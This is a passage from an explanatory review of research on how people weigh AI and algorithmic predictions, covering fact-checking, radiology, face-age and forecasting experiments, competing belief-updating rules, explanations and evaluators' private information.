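The participants responded much too strongly to their own evidence but only slightly too weakly to the AI. In the equation from the radiology study, a Bayesian would put a weight of 1 on each source, but they put 0.8 on the AI and 1.6 on their own information. Perfect updating would raise their accuracy by 2.2 percentage points. Correcting only their overconfidence would raise it by 1.7 points, while correcting only their neglect of the AI would raise it by 0.1.

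The researchers did not preregister this analysis, and it rests on strong assumptions. It assumes that all participants combine the two sources in the same way, and that the time they spent, their clicks on the search link and their reported use of outside sources capture every way the AI's probability affected what they found out. The method also does not account for careless answers. If people whose evidence supports an answer of 75% sometimes put the slider at 60% and sometimes at 90%, their answers will vary more than their evidence justifies, and the method will count the extra variation as overconfidence. The radiology study used other radiologists' readings to limit this distortion.

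Updating errors caused only some of the participants' mistakes. The best formula for combining their answers with the AI's probability got 75.3% of statements right, compared with 73.3% for the participants themselves across both stages. Better updating would therefore have prevented at least 7.7% of their wrong classifications, and possibly more, because people may have had information that their answers did not reflect.

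People also worked a little less hard when they saw the AI's probability. They spent about 48 seconds on each statement without it. Seeing it cut that time by seven seconds for statements that the AI rated above 75%, but by only one second for those between 25% and 75%. This hardly affected the quality of their information overall. The clearest loss was on statements that the AI rated below 25%, where people's own evidence pointed to the right answer 2.7 percentage points less often.

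### Letting the AI decide some cases

An organisation can limit the harm from under-response without knowing its cause, by letting the AI make the decision in cases where people would do worse than it. V(x) identifies these cases. If people's accuracy depends only on the probability they see, V(x) also predicts how well other policies will work. Agarwal and colleagues made such predictions after the first stage and tested them in the second.

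| Who decides | Predicted accuracy | Accuracy in the second stage |
|---|---|---|
| People, without the AI's probability | 67.3% | 68.9% |
| People, with one of three rough probabilities | 73.2% | 72.5% |
| People, with the AI's exact probability | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| The AI when confident, otherwise people without its probability | 74.8% | 74.7% |
| The AI when confident, otherwise people with its probability | 75.1% | 74.9% |

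Under the best policy, the AI decides alone when its probability is below 33% or above 69%, and people decide the other cases after seeing its probability. This policy was 1.6 points more accurate than leaving every case to the AI. But showing people the AI's probability in those other cases made no detectable difference to accuracy, because a probability between 33% and 69% contains little information.

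The prediction was furthest off for people who did not have the AI's probability. They did better than expected, probably because the statements on which the AI is confident are also somewhat easier for people.

A designer might instead exaggerate the AI's probabilities, so that people who respond too weakly still reach the right answer. The researchers calculated the best way to do this for people who respond to the exaggerated figures as if they were accurate. The AI would report 100% whenever its real probability was at least 75%, and 0% whenever it was 32% or less. Accuracy would be 74.7% at first. Once people learned what the figures meant, it would fall to 73.3%, below the 73.5% they achieved with the AI's real probabilities.

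GPT-4o is now an old model, so the researchers repeated the calculation with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026. With web access, Sol classified 86.4% of a sample of 5,000 statements correctly. Its real accuracy is probably higher, because 12 of the 20 apparent errors they checked came from wrong or ambiguous answers in the database.

With Sol, the share of statements left to people under the best policy falls from 45.5% to 13.9%. The predicted accuracy of this policy is 86.7%, hardly better than Sol alone. If people decided every case with Sol's probabilities on screen, they would be right only 83.0% of the time, more than three percentage points below Sol alone. People who saw GPT-4o's probabilities did about as well as GPT-4o. Overconfidence reduces accuracy more when the AI is better, because people are more often wrong to overrule it. These predictions are based on the 2024 participants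 and assume that people would treat a probability of 80% from Sol just as they treated one from GPT-4o.

### Calibration and the gains from AI

If overconfidence is the main obstacle, people whose confidence matches their accuracy should gain more from an AI. Caplin, Deming and colleagues (2024) tested this in *The ABC's of Who Benefits from Working with AI* by asking 732 people to judge whether the person in each of 160 photographs was over 21. About two-thirds of the participants saw an AI's estimate of the probability that the person was over 21 for half of the photographs. They knew that the AI was more accurate than the average participant but less accurate than the best.

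The researchers measured each participant's ability and calibration on the photographs they classified without AI help. Ability was the share of photographs a person classified correctly. Calibration was the difference between this share and the person's average confidence, with a smaller difference meaning better calibration. Someone who is 80% sure on average but right only 65% of the time is off by 15 points. Almost 80% of the participants were overconfident, and average confidence exceeded accuracy by 10.6 points.

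The AI raised accuracy by 6.9 percentage points, from about 65.5%. Less able people gained more. Among people of equal ability, those who were one standard deviation better calibrated gained an extra 1.4 points. Even so, 68% of the people who had the AI's help did worse than they would have by copying its answers.

In an appendix to the published version, Caplin and colleagues separated the photographs that the AI got right from those it got wrong. When the AI was right, people gained 2.5 points less from it for each standard deviation of excess confidence, as one would expect if overconfident people overrule good advice. When the AI was wrong, it seemed to hurt less confident people more, but that estimate was too imprecise to rely on.

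The participants differed in calibration to begin with, so another trait might explain the result, although controlling for scores on a short intelligence test hardly changed it. The AI reduced the gap in accuracy between stronger and weaker participants by 34%. Caplin and colleagues estimated that it would have reduced the gap by 61% if everyone had been perfectly calibrated, because the weaker participants also tended to be worse calibrated. Calibration can be taught, sometimes in less than an hour, but the experiment did not test whether such training helps people use an AI.

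The evidence from experts is weaker. Martin found that the radiologists' calibration was related to how much they gained only among those of similar accuracy. This is probably because the more accurate radiologists were also better calibrated and had less room to improve. Because accuracy and calibration were so closely related, it is hard to separate their effects.

Martin's measure also treats too much and too little confidence as equally bad, so it doesn't test overconfidence directly. In a version that distinguished them, more confident radiologists appeared to gain less, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Martin, who also co-wrote the photograph study, did not preregister the radiology analysis.

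### Are experts different?

The radiologists' estimated weight on the AI was only 0.26, which Agarwal and colleagues called automation neglect. The conflict with the fact-checking study is partly about terminology. Automation neglect means giving the AI less weight than one's own judgment, so the term also fits the fact-checkers, who gave the AI a weight of 0.8 and their own judgment 1.6. The studies do disagree about which weight is further from the Bayesian value of 1, since it was the weight on the AI for the radiologists but the weight on their own judgment for the fact-checkers.

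Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky suggest that professionals tend to understand their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs overrate themselves but are more open to advice. That is plausible, but the two groups differed in more than expertise. The fact-checkers saw the right answer after every statement, so they could confirm that the AI was as reliable as they had been told. They could also search the web, which GPT-4o could not do, so their information overlapped little with the AI's. The radiologists looked at the same X-rays as their AI, so they were partly justified in giving its predictions little weight.

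The methods also differ. The main radiology estimate treats a radiologist's unaided probability as the correct starting point. In the example of the two checkers, the overconfident checker would say 14% before seeing the AI's prediction and 40% afterwards, which is the correct Bayesian update from 14%. A method that starts from the stated 14% will therefore find no error. The fact-checking method starts from the 25% that the evidence supports, so it detects the overconfidence.

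A similar correction in the radiology study put both weights at about 0.6. If the radiologists had been as overconfident as the fact-checkers, the weight on their own belief should have been well above 1. The correction weakens the case that they underrated the AI, but it is not evidence that they overrated themselves. Overconfidence is a fairly well-supported explanation for weak responses among lay people who know how accurate an AI is, but the cause among experts is still unclear.

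The fact-checking method does not require anyone to judge the same case twice, so researchers could try it on all 227 radiologists, whose readings are public. But the researchers would have to assume that all the radiologists update in the same way, which is doubtful because some did better with the AI and others did worse.

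## How do people update when they do not know how the algorithm works?

The radiologists and the fact-checkers read about their AI's accuracy before they began. Many evaluators never get this information, and a doctor who has learned how much to trust one version of a program may know little about the next version.

Bayes' rule gives no single answer to people who do not know how an algorithm works, because they have no likelihood ratio to put into it. Suppose a judge puts the risk of a missed hearing at 30% and then sees a flag from an unexplained tool. Moving to 45% is correct if the judge thinks a flag is 1.9 times as likely for defendants who miss their hearings as for those who attend. Staying at 30% is correct if the judge thinks the flags are random, and dropping to 20% can be correct if the judge thinks the tool is usually wrong. We cannot call any of these answers a mistake unless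 we know what the judge believes about the tool.

In *Inertial Updating with General Information*, Dominiak, Kovach and Tserenjigmid (2026) study people who receive statements such as "A is more likely than B" without knowing what process produced them. They prove that almost any way of revising beliefs then agrees with Bayes' rule under some assumption about that process. The proof needs only a mild condition on how people respond to plain facts: when they learn that one of several things has happened, none of those things may seem less likely to them than before, and everything else must seem less likely.

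Bayes' rule still limits how people can update. Someone who is completely certain can never change their mind, because odds of zero stay at zero whatever they are multiplied by. A judge who multiplies the odds by 1.9 when one defendant is flagged needs a reason to multiply them by 5 when the next is. The reason may be that the first flag repeated more of what the judge already knew, so uneven responses do not prove an error.

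### An algorithm that may be good or useless

An evaluator who does not know an algorithm's likelihood ratio can still use Bayes' rule by considering several possible values. The judge in an earlier example did this with two descriptions of a risk tool, and learned which was more likely when a flagged defendant turned up for court. An evaluator can also learn something about an algorithm before seeing any outcome.

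Suppose a doctor thinks that a patient has a 5% chance of having a certain illness, and a new program predicts that the patient is ill. The doctor considers two possibilities equally likely: the program is right 90% of the time, for ill and healthy patients alike, or it is no better than a coin toss. The chance of this prediction is then:

if the patient is ill: ½ × 0.9 + ½ × 0.5 = 0.7

if the patient is healthy: ½ × 0.1 + ½ × 0.5 = 0.3

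The likelihood ratio is 0.7/0.3, or 2.33. Multiplying the prior odds of 5 to 95 by 2.33 gives odds of 0.12, so the doctor's case belief rises only from 5% to 11%. If the doctor had known that the program was 90% accurate, the ratio would have been 9 and the belief would have risen to 32%.

The prediction also lowers the doctor's opinion of the program. A good program would predict illness for only 14% of patients like this one (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1), whereas a useless one would do so for 50%. The probability that the program is good therefore falls from 50% to 0.14/(0.14 + 0.50), or 22%, before anyone knows whether the patient is ill. If the patient turns out to be healthy, it will fall further, to 17%. If the patient turns out to be ill, it will rise to 64%.

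The two beliefs are consistent. There is a 22% chance that the program is good, in which case the patient's risk is 32%, and a 78% chance that it is useless, in which case the risk is still 5%. The weighted average is 11%. The doctor will also respond less to the program next time. If it predicts illness for another patient with a 5% risk, the doctor should raise that estimate only to 7%.

A doctor who starts at 50% becomes 70% sure that the patient is ill, but their opinion of the program stays the same, because a good program and a useless one would each predict illness for half of such patients. A doctor who starts at 95% goes up to 98% and becomes more confident that the program is good, at 63%. The prediction changes the belief about the patient by 20 points for the doctor who starts at 50%, compared with 6 points for the one who starts at 5% and 3 points for the one who starts at 95%.

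Noor and Yang (2026), in *Belief Updating without Complete Trust*, study the general case, in which someone hears how a source works but doesn't fully believe it. Such a person can average the stated account with an alternative, weighting each by how much they believe it:

chance of a signal = trust × chance under the stated account + (1 − trust) × chance under the alternative

Trust then rises after a signal only if that signal was more likely under the stated account than under the alternative. As a result, rare signals are less convincing than common ones of the same nominal strength. Suppose a vendor describes a program that flags 90% of ill patients and 10% of healthy ones, and a stricter version that flags 9% and 1%. The likelihood ratio is 9 for both, so a flag from either should raise a fully trusting doctor's estimate of the chance of illness from 50% to 90%. Suppose instead that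 the doctor thinks there is an even chance that the program is faulty and flags half of all patients at random. A flag from the first version raises this doctor's estimate to 70%, but a flag from the stricter version raises it only to 54%, because a faulty program would flag patients much more often than the stricter version would. Noor and Yang cite a 2026 experiment by Saeed in which people updated less, on average, when a signal of the same strength was rarer.

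### Judging an algorithm by whether it agrees

Philosophers worked out much of this reasoning for human witnesses. In a model by Bovens and Hartmann, a reliable witness reports the truth and an unreliable one answers at random, so an implausible report makes the witness look less reliable. *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content* (Collins, Hahn and colleagues, 2018) tested whether people reason this way. Participants read claims such as "One of the best remedies against a severe cough is valium", attributed to a nurse or to a drug addict. Unexpected claims lowered participants' opinion of the source and expected ones raised it, although nobody told them whether the claims were true.

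People similarly rely more on an algorithm that has agreed with them when they don't know how accurate it is. Lu and Yin (2021), in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, asked online workers to predict whether people at real speed-dating events wanted to see their dates again. The workers made a prediction, saw a model's prediction and then gave a final answer. In the first 20 cases, which people in a pilot study had answered confidently and mostly in agreement with each other, the model matched the majority answer 40%, 70% or 100% of the time, depending on the group. The workers never learned how accurate the model was. All groups then saw the same ten further cases, and workers followed the model more if it had agreed with people more often in the first 20.

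In a second experiment, Lu and Yin showed people the model's accuracy on the first 20 cases, either 50% or 80%, before the last ten. How much people then relied on the model depended mostly on this figure, and how often it had agreed with them earlier no longer mattered much. People seem to judge a model by how often it agrees with them when they cannot see how accurate it has been.

Agreement is a good substitute for confirmed outcomes only if people's own confidence is justified. Suppose the doctor in the earlier example sees 100 patients and gives each a 5% risk. Each prediction of illness multiplies the odds that the program is good by 0.14/0.50, or 0.28, and each prediction of health multiplies them by 0.86/0.50, or 1.72. If 5% of the patients really are ill, a program that is 90% accurate will predict illness for about 14 of them, and the doctor will become practically certain that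 it is good without seeing any diagnosis confirmed.

If 30% of the patients are ill, the same program will predict illness for about 34 patients. The doctor will then put the chance that the program is good at less than one in a thousand, even though it is right 90% of the time. The fact-checkers were similarly overconfident. An overconfident evaluator without feedback can therefore reason correctly at every step and still reject an excellent algorithm. Lu and Yin point out that people may also rely too much on a model that shares their biases, because its predictions will keep matching theirs.

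### One hundred and sixty faces

The derived example shows how a Bayesian would handle an algorithm of unknown quality. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, the economists Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid measured how people handle one. "DGP" stands for data-generating process, here the process that produces an AI's recommendations.

The researchers recruited 377 Americans online and showed each the 160 photographs that Caplin and colleagues had used. Participants used a slider to estimate the probability that the person pictured was over 21. An "AI Assistant" then displayed one of two labels, "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and participants could change their estimate. More accurate estimates gave a better chance of winning a $6 bonus, and the first and final estimates counted equally. Participants did not learn the person's real age. After removing 68 rounds in which people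 ran out of time, the researchers had 60,252 pairs of estimates.

About half of the participants learned nothing about the AI. The others read that it was right about 76% of the time, that this was better than most people do, and that it used only the photograph. They also learned that it correctly labelled about 83% of the people over 21 and 70% of those under 21.

Participants left their answer unchanged 78.6% of the time. They nearly always did so when they were at least 90% sure that someone was over 21 and the AI agreed, and the average change in these cases was less than one percentage point. The largest changes came when the AI contradicted people who were almost certain. Those who had put the probability that someone was over 21 at 10% or less, and then saw the "Over 21" label, raised it from 2.5% to 31.8% on average. When the AI contradicted people who were almost certain that someone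 was over 21, they lowered the probability from 97.6% to 77.6% on average. But people whose first answer leaned only slightly against the AI, within ten points of 50%, moved only about eight points towards it.

On average, people stopped responding to agreement once their first answer was far enough toward the label. Estimated average movement was close to zero after an "Over 21" label when the first answer was above 0.62, and after an "Under 21" label when it was below 0.31.

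Individual participants differed widely from these averages. Thirty-two never changed an answer, and another 302 changed their answers less than half the time. Only 46.7% individually showed clear stopping points for both labels. People who rated the AI as more accurate moved further towards it when they disagreed with it, and people who were more confident in their own first answers moved less. Since the survey came after the task, we can't tell whether these opinions affected how far people moved.

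The final answers were more accurate than the first ones, at 66.2% against 61.8%, but people would have reached 76.3% by copying the AI.

### What the information about the AI changed

The accuracy figures made almost no difference to updating. Participants left 78.6% of their answers unchanged whether or not they had read the figures, and the stopping points were nearly the same. The figures also barely changed what people thought of the AI, so this result does not show that accuracy figures are useless. After the task, participants who had read that the AI was 76% accurate estimated its accuracy at 68% on average, compared with 67% among those who had not. The figures did make individual estimates more accurate, reducing the average error from 18 points to 14.

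Accuracy figures had more effect in an earlier experiment, *The Value of AI Guidance in Human Examination of Synthetically-Generated Faces* (2022), in which people tried to spot computer-generated faces. They performed better when they knew how accurate the AI was than when they had to judge its accuracy by watching it. When the researchers falsely described a 60% accurate AI as 90% accurate, people agreed with it slightly more often. People who correctly believed their AI was 90% accurate were still right only 65% of the time.

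An evaluator who has looked at a face and feels sure that the person is 17 also needs to know how often the AI is right about faces like that one, which they can't work out from its accuracy of 76% across all faces.

### Three rules for the same face

Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid compared three rules that might describe how people respond to the labels. For example, someone might think there is a 5% chance that a person is over 21 and then see the "Over 21" label.

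The quasi-Bayesian rule is the weighted equation from the radiology study with a constant added, which allows for a general leaning towards "over 21". In this experiment, the label had a likelihood ratio of 0.825/0.300, or 2.75. With the weights that best fit the data, the rule gives:

log posterior odds = 0.51 × 1.01 + 0.78 × (−2.94) + 0.14 = −1.64

That is a probability of 16%.

The contraction rule comes from Ke, Wu and Zhao (2022), in *Learning from a Black Box*, who argue that people often know too little about an algorithm to use Bayes' rule. Instead, they turn each recommendation into one typical belief that agrees with it and move part of the way there:

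posterior = ε × prior + (1 − ε) × recommended belief

The best-fitting recommended belief for the "Over 21" label was 85%, and ε was 0.70. The person's updated belief is therefore 0.70 × 5% + 0.30 × 85%, or 29%.

Under inertial updating, the rule that Dominiak and colleagues propose, people treat a recommendation as a range of acceptable beliefs. "More likely Over 21" allows any probability from 50% to 100%. People find the acceptable belief nearest to their own and, in the weighted version of the rule, move part of the way to it:

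posterior = w × prior + (1 − w) × nearest acceptable belief

With w at 0.44, someone who starts at 5% moves to 0.44 × 5% + 0.56 × 50%, or 30%. Someone who already thinks the person is probably over 21 does not change their estimate. A more flexible version lets people take the label to imply a probability above 50%. In the best fit, they took "Over 21" to mean at least 68% and moved less of the way there, which gives 31%.

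The table compares the rules at other starting points, giving the change in percentage points after an "Over 21" label. The first row applies the doctor's reasoning to this task, assuming the AI is either 90% accurate or useless. The last row gives people's average change for first answers of up to 10%, 40% to 50%, and at least 90%.

| | From 5% | From 45% | From 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian unsure of the AI's quality | +6 | +21 | +3 |
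| Quasi-Bayesian rule | +11 | +17 | 0 |
| Contraction rule | +24 | +12 | −3 |
| Inertial updating | +25 | +3 | 0 |
| Inertial updating, flexible version | +26 | +9 | 0 |
| Participants | +29 | +8 | less than 1 |

The flexible version of inertial updating fitted best overall. The researchers estimated each rule from 70% of the data and used it to predict the rest. They then calculated how much of the predictable variation in people's answers each rule captured, relative to a baseline in which nobody changes an answer. The flexible version captured 95%, the simple version and the contraction rule about 91% each, and the quasi-Bayesian rule 42%. The simple version did about as well as the contraction rule with one adjustable number instead of four.

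These results call for some caution because two of the three researchers had helped to invent inertial updating, although they had preregistered the plan to compare rules by their predictions. No rule described everyone. The quasi-Bayesian rule still predicted 38% of participants better than flexible inertial updating did.

In the simple version, a recommendation never moves people past 50%, so it can weaken an opinion but not reverse it. Yet participants got more faces right after seeing the labels, which suggests that some did change their answers. The flexible version allows this, but only for people who were already close to 50%. With the estimated values, the "Over 21" label changes the answer of someone who initially put the chance that the person was over 21 between about 37% and 50%.

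The rules also differ when independent algorithms keep giving the same recommendation. A Bayesian who considers them informative becomes almost certain. Under the contraction rule, belief settles at the recommended figure, here 85%, and each new recommendation reduces the influence of everything before it. Ke and colleagues show that people who follow this rule can therefore favour the most recent recommendation. The face experiment could not test this, because each photograph received only one label.

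### Why near-certain people moved so far

Like the doctor in the earlier example, someone who is nearly certain should respond to a surprising prediction by barely changing their belief about the case and thinking less of the program. The participants instead changed their beliefs most when they had been nearly certain. A Bayesian would need a likelihood ratio of about 18 to go from 2.5% to 32%, but only 1.4 to go from 45% to 53%. The label's real ratio was 2.75, and no single belief about the AI's accuracy produces both changes.

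The researchers also fitted a quasi-Bayesian rule that let the label's value depend on the first answer, because the label might be worth more for some faces than for others. This improved the predictions only slightly.

Learning about the AI does not explain the pattern either. If surprising labels led people to think the AI was less reliable, they should respond less to its next label. People changed their next answer less often after keeping a near-certain belief that the AI had contradicted. But after accounting for differences between participants, and for their first answer and the AI's label on the next face, the gap shrank from about 11 percentage points to less than one, which could easily be chance. This does not contradict Lu and Yin, whose groups saw models that agreed with them to different degrees over 20 cases, whereas everyone here saw the same AI.

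A more likely explanation is that people who put the slider at 2.5% were not that sure. Participants were right only 62% of the time before they saw the AI's labels, yet they often gave extreme answers. Someone who says 2.5% but would admit they could easily be wrong has good reason to change their answer a lot. Consistent with this explanation, the researchers calculated that updating would have helped people most in these cases. A contradiction may also make people look at the photograph again. The experiment can't separate these causes, and an average of 32% could mean that everyone moved part of the way or that a minority switched sides completely.

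The same pattern may extend beyond this task. Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid reanalysed the chest X-ray data and found signs of it among radiologists who saw confident AI predictions. It also doesn't seem specific to advice from machines. In another data set, collected by Vodrahalli and colleagues, people responded in much the same way to identical advice whether it was labelled as coming from a human or an AI.

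### Do explanations improve updating?

If opacity is the problem, showing evaluators how the algorithm reached its prediction can help them see which cases deserve more weight. Suppose an algorithm is right 80% of the time, which gives a likelihood ratio of 4, but it is right 90% of the time on three-quarters of its cases and at chance on the rest. An explanation that reveals which kind of case this is replaces the ratio of 4 with either 9 or 1. An evaluator who starts at 30% should then move to 79% or stay at 30%, instead of moving to 63% every time. An explanation that only makes the algorithm look more impressive will increase the evaluator's response on every case, including those where the algorithm does no better than chance.

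Recent experiments provide more evidence for the second effect than for the first. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested written explanations of AI advice that drew on several kinds of data. It measured appropriate reliance, meaning following correct advice and overriding wrong advice. Explanations raised this by 2.1 percentage points when people saw one combined recommendation, and by 3.8 points when they saw a separate one for each kind of data. However, people did not become better at spotting mistakes. They overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% of the time with them, a difference that could easily be chance. Explanations also had about the same effect on whether people followed advice when it was right as when it was wrong. The same improvement would occur if explanations just made people more willing to follow an AI that is usually right.

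People's existing opinion of an AI may also affect what they look at. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), participants checked facts with an AI that offered both an explanation and the underlying evidence. Those who used the explanations more tended to trust the AI more, while those who used the evidence more tended to trust it less. One participant wrote, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". For at least this person, distrust seems to have come before checking the evidence and prompted it. If that is typical, the people who rely most on an AI will be the least likely to check it.

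Arizona State University's *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) describes a field experiment by the information systems researcher Tian Lu in which some loan evaluators could see the main factors behind an algorithm's recommendation and others could not. Evaluators who saw the factors did not disagree with the algorithm much more often, but their overrides were more selective and more often improved the decision. They were especially likely to disagree when the factors seemed to contradict each other. Evaluators and the algorithm together rejected fewer good borrowers without approving significantly more who later defaulted. The university's account gives no figures, so the size of the improvement is unclear.

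Contradictory factors gave the loan evaluators a reason to doubt a particular recommendation, whereas a fluent written explanation may sound as convincing when it is wrong as when it is right. The evaluators' professional experience may also have helped them recognise the contradictions.

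## What can an evaluator with little prior information learn from a prediction?

An evaluator who meets a new algorithm may not know how often it is right, which facts it uses, or what kinds of people and treatments its training data covered. Learning one of these does not reveal the others. For example, a doctor can count a program's correct predictions for a year without learning whether it uses the nurse's notes, and a vendor can list every input without saying how accurate the program is.

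### Counting correct predictions

The doctor in the earlier example was unsure whether a program was right 90% of the time or no better than a coin toss. About a dozen patients with confirmed diagnoses would usually settle that, but most real comparisons are closer. Suppose a hospital wants to know whether a program beats a standard of 70% accuracy, and the program is in fact right 80% of the time. Statisticians usually accept a 5% chance of finding a difference where there is none, and want an 80% chance of detecting a real one. These conventions supply the figures 1.96 and 0.84 in the formula for the number of cases:

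n = (1.96 × √(0.7 × 0.3) + 0.84 × √(0.8 × 0.2))² / (0.8 − 0.7)² ≈ 152

The hospital therefore needs about 150 cases with known outcomes. If the program were right only 75% of the time, it would need about 640. If the hospital is comparing the program's accuracy with the doctor's, and must estimate both from these cases, it needs about 300 instead of 150, assuming the doctor and the program make mistakes independently.

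A doctor can change their mind before the results are statistically significant, but a Bayesian would also learn slowly here. A doctor who thinks the program is equally likely to be 80% or 70% accurate should multiply the odds that it is 80% accurate by 0.8/0.7, or 1.14, after each correct prediction, and by 0.2/0.3, or 0.67, after each wrong one. If the program gets 16 of the first 20 patients right, the doctor should be only 63% sure that it is 80% accurate. This rises to 78% after 40 correct predictions out of 50, and to 98% after 120 out of 150. A doctor who is convinced after 20 patients has therefore probably moved too fast, and it may be reasonable to still be undecided after a month.

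Rare outcomes make this much slower. If 5% of patients have an illness, a program that always predicts "healthy" is right 95% of the time, so the doctor has to check the program's accuracy on ill and healthy patients separately. To find out whether the program detects 80% of ill patients or only 70%, the doctor needs about 150 ill patients, or about 3,000 patients in all. At the cancer rate in the Swedish mammography trial, about 6 in 1,000, the same test would take about 25,000 women. These figures also apply only if the evaluator learns every outcome, and many evaluators never do.

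One doctor will rarely see enough cases, but a hospital can pool its records and tell its doctors what it finds. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) tested a related shortcut. People labelled 30 items with an AI's help, and some of them also read descriptions of the kinds of items the AI tended to get wrong. The descriptions improved performance on reviews and pictures of birds, and people who had them also kept improving as they worked. On satellite images, people who read the descriptions did much better at first than those working without an AI, but about the same by the end.

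### Facts the algorithm does not have

An evaluator who knows exactly how accurate an algorithm is must still decide when to override it. A good reason to do so is private information, meaning a relevant fact that the evaluator knows and the algorithm lacks.

Suppose an algorithm forecasts that a shop will sell 100 units of each of two products. The manager knows nothing unusual about the first product and forecasts 80. For the second, the manager also expects ordinary sales of 80, but knows that a school has ordered 60 more, so forecasts 140. If the algorithm is right about ordinary sales, the best forecasts are 100 and 160. A manager who averages the two forecasts each time will predict 90 and 120, which is too far from the algorithm's forecast for the first product and much too close to it for the second.

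A little algebra shows why no fixed weight can work. If w is the weight on the manager's own forecast, then:

final forecast = algorithm's forecast + w × (manager's error about ordinary sales + private adjustment)

A low w discards most of what the manager knows about the school, while a high w includes most of the manager's error about ordinary sales. The manager should instead leave the algorithm's forecast unchanged for the first product and add 60 to it for the second.

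In *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong use the term "naïve advice weighting" for giving an algorithm's predictions a fixed weight. They asked people online to predict demand for 20 products with the help of an algorithm's predictions. As the researchers had expected, participants tended to give the algorithm much the same weight whether or not they had valuable private information, which increased their prediction error by 20–61%.

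The same researchers tested two remedies. In one experiment, they showed people which facts the algorithm used, but not how it combined them, and prediction error fell by 25%. In another, they tried to get people to stop averaging and to depart from the algorithm only on the basis of private information, which reduced error by 34%. The written explanations of AI advice in the previous section did not help people spot mistakes, but a list of inputs has a narrower use. The manager can check it to see whether the algorithm already uses the school's order.

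An organisation can build this remedy into the question it asks. In *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms*, Ibrahim, Kim and Tong propose asking people only how much the algorithm should adjust its forecast for information it does not use. They prove that this question leads to more accurate predictions than asking for a complete forecast, because human judgment contains random error. In the example, the manager would answer 0 and 60, and the bad guess about ordinary sales would not enter the calculation.

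Sales managers can often name the fact that an algorithm lacks, but a doctor's impression of a patient is harder to separate from the medical record. *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (Alur, Raghavan and Shah, 2024) offers a way to test whether such impressions add information. The test uses cases that are indistinguishable to the algorithm, such as patients with the same test results and history. If a doctor's judgments still help to predict which of these patients will become ill, the doctor must be using information that the algorithm does not have. If they don't, the doctor has no private information on these cases and should not adjust the prediction.

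### What a forecast reveals about past patients

Some predictions are about an outcome that the evaluator's decision can change, such as how long a patient will live. A prediction of survival time depends on how doctors treated the patients in the training data, even if treatment is not one of the program's inputs.

*2-Step Agent* (Nyberg, Tugnoli and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a program that predicts that a cancer patient has two months to live. If similar patients in the past received very little treatment, heavy treatment might extend this patient's life. If they received the heaviest treatment available, it would be better to offer palliative care instead. The same accurate prediction can therefore support opposite decisions, depending on how the doctor believes past patients were treated.

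The model describes an ideal Bayesian doctor. The doctor knows what type of formula the program uses, which inputs it has, and that it was trained on data from 1,000 past patients, but never sees those patients' records. The doctor first uses the program's forecast to revise their beliefs about both the past patients and the effect of the treatment, then uses the revised beliefs to choose a dose.

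In the simulated world, two equations determine what happened to past patients, apart from some random variation:

dose = 0.125 × body weight + 2

months of survival = 12 − 0.1 × body weight + effect × dose

The true effect is one month per unit of the drug. A patient with a body weight of 80 would typically have received 12 units and survived for 12 − 8 + 12 = 16 months, so a good program predicts 16 months for a new patient of that weight. The doctor can give 10 units or 20, and chooses 20 only if the extra 10 units seem likely to add more than five months. They add ten months, so the patient survives for 24 months instead of 14, and 20 units is the right dose.

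Suppose the doctor is right about the drug but thinks that similar patients typically received 30 units. The doctor then expects the program to predict 12 − 8 + 30 = 34 months, and is surprised to see 16. Either the drug is weaker than the doctor thought or past doses were lower. In the model, the doctor is fairly sure about past doses, to within a unit or so, but quite unsure about the drug, and so attributes the shortfall almost entirely to the drug. Without the drug, the patient would live four months. If 30 units added only 12 more, each unit adds 0.4 months, and the extra 10 units would add only four. Because of the forecast, the doctor gives the lower dose, and the patient lives ten months less than they would have on the higher one.

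The next table compares this doctor with two others, using the same equations and treating beliefs about past doses as fixed.

| Doctor's mistake | Forecast the doctor expects | Believed effect per unit, before and after seeing 16 months | Dose without and with the forecast | Patient's survival without and with the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16 months | 1, then 1 | 20, then 20 | 24, then 24 months |
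| Thinks the drug adds only 0.2 months per unit | 6.4 months | 0.2, then 1 | 10, then 20 | 14, then 24 months |
| Thinks past patients received 30 units | 34 months | 1, then 0.4 | 20, then 10 | 24, then 14 months |

A forecast can therefore correct a doctor's mistake about the drug, as long as the doctor is right about past treatment. Nyberg and colleagues found the same two patterns when they simulated the full model, running each setting 50 times with new training data. Wrong beliefs about average survival also distorted the doctor's view of the drug, but only extreme ones changed the dose.

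A doctor's beliefs about past patients' body weight made no difference as long as the program used the right type of formula. But when the researchers forced the program's prediction line through zero, even a moderate mistake about body weight could lead to harmful decisions, because the slope of such a line depends on how heavy the past patients were, and a doctor who is wrong about that will misread the forecast. These results hardly changed when the researchers gave each patient up to 32 characteristics instead of one.

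Harm in this example requires a large mistake. The doctor switches to the lower dose only if he believes that past patients received at least 24 units, twice the real amount. A doctor who underestimates past doses will overrate the drug and still correctly give 20 units. With a different threshold or a less helpful drug, underestimating past doses could also cause harm.

The simulations show what can happen to a perfect reasoner, but they don't measure how often real doctors hold such beliefs. They also cover only one forecast. The mistaken doctor would expect a patient on 10 units to live for eight months, but would then see the patient live for 14. Survival varies by only about a tenth of a month between similar simulated patients, so the doctor would notice the mistake from that single result. Real patients vary far more, so a doctor might need to see many of them to notice.

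The mistaken doctor lacks a description of how past patients were treated. Better reasoning would not help, because the doctor already reasons perfectly. A more accurate program would not help either, because 16 months is the right forecast for patients on the usual dose. Nyberg and colleagues point out that recent reporting guidelines recommend that developers describe past treatment. They also suggest that hospitals ask doctors about their beliefs before introducing a program, simulate the effects, and correct any belief that leads to worse decisions. Nobody knows whether this would work with real doctors, who may not update their beliefs as the doctor in the model does.

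### Judging an AI as if it were a person

People who know little about an AI still form expectations of it, partly from what they know about other people. Someone who can solve a hard equation can almost certainly add up a bill. If the same were true of AI, an evaluator could learn a lot about a system from one impressive answer.

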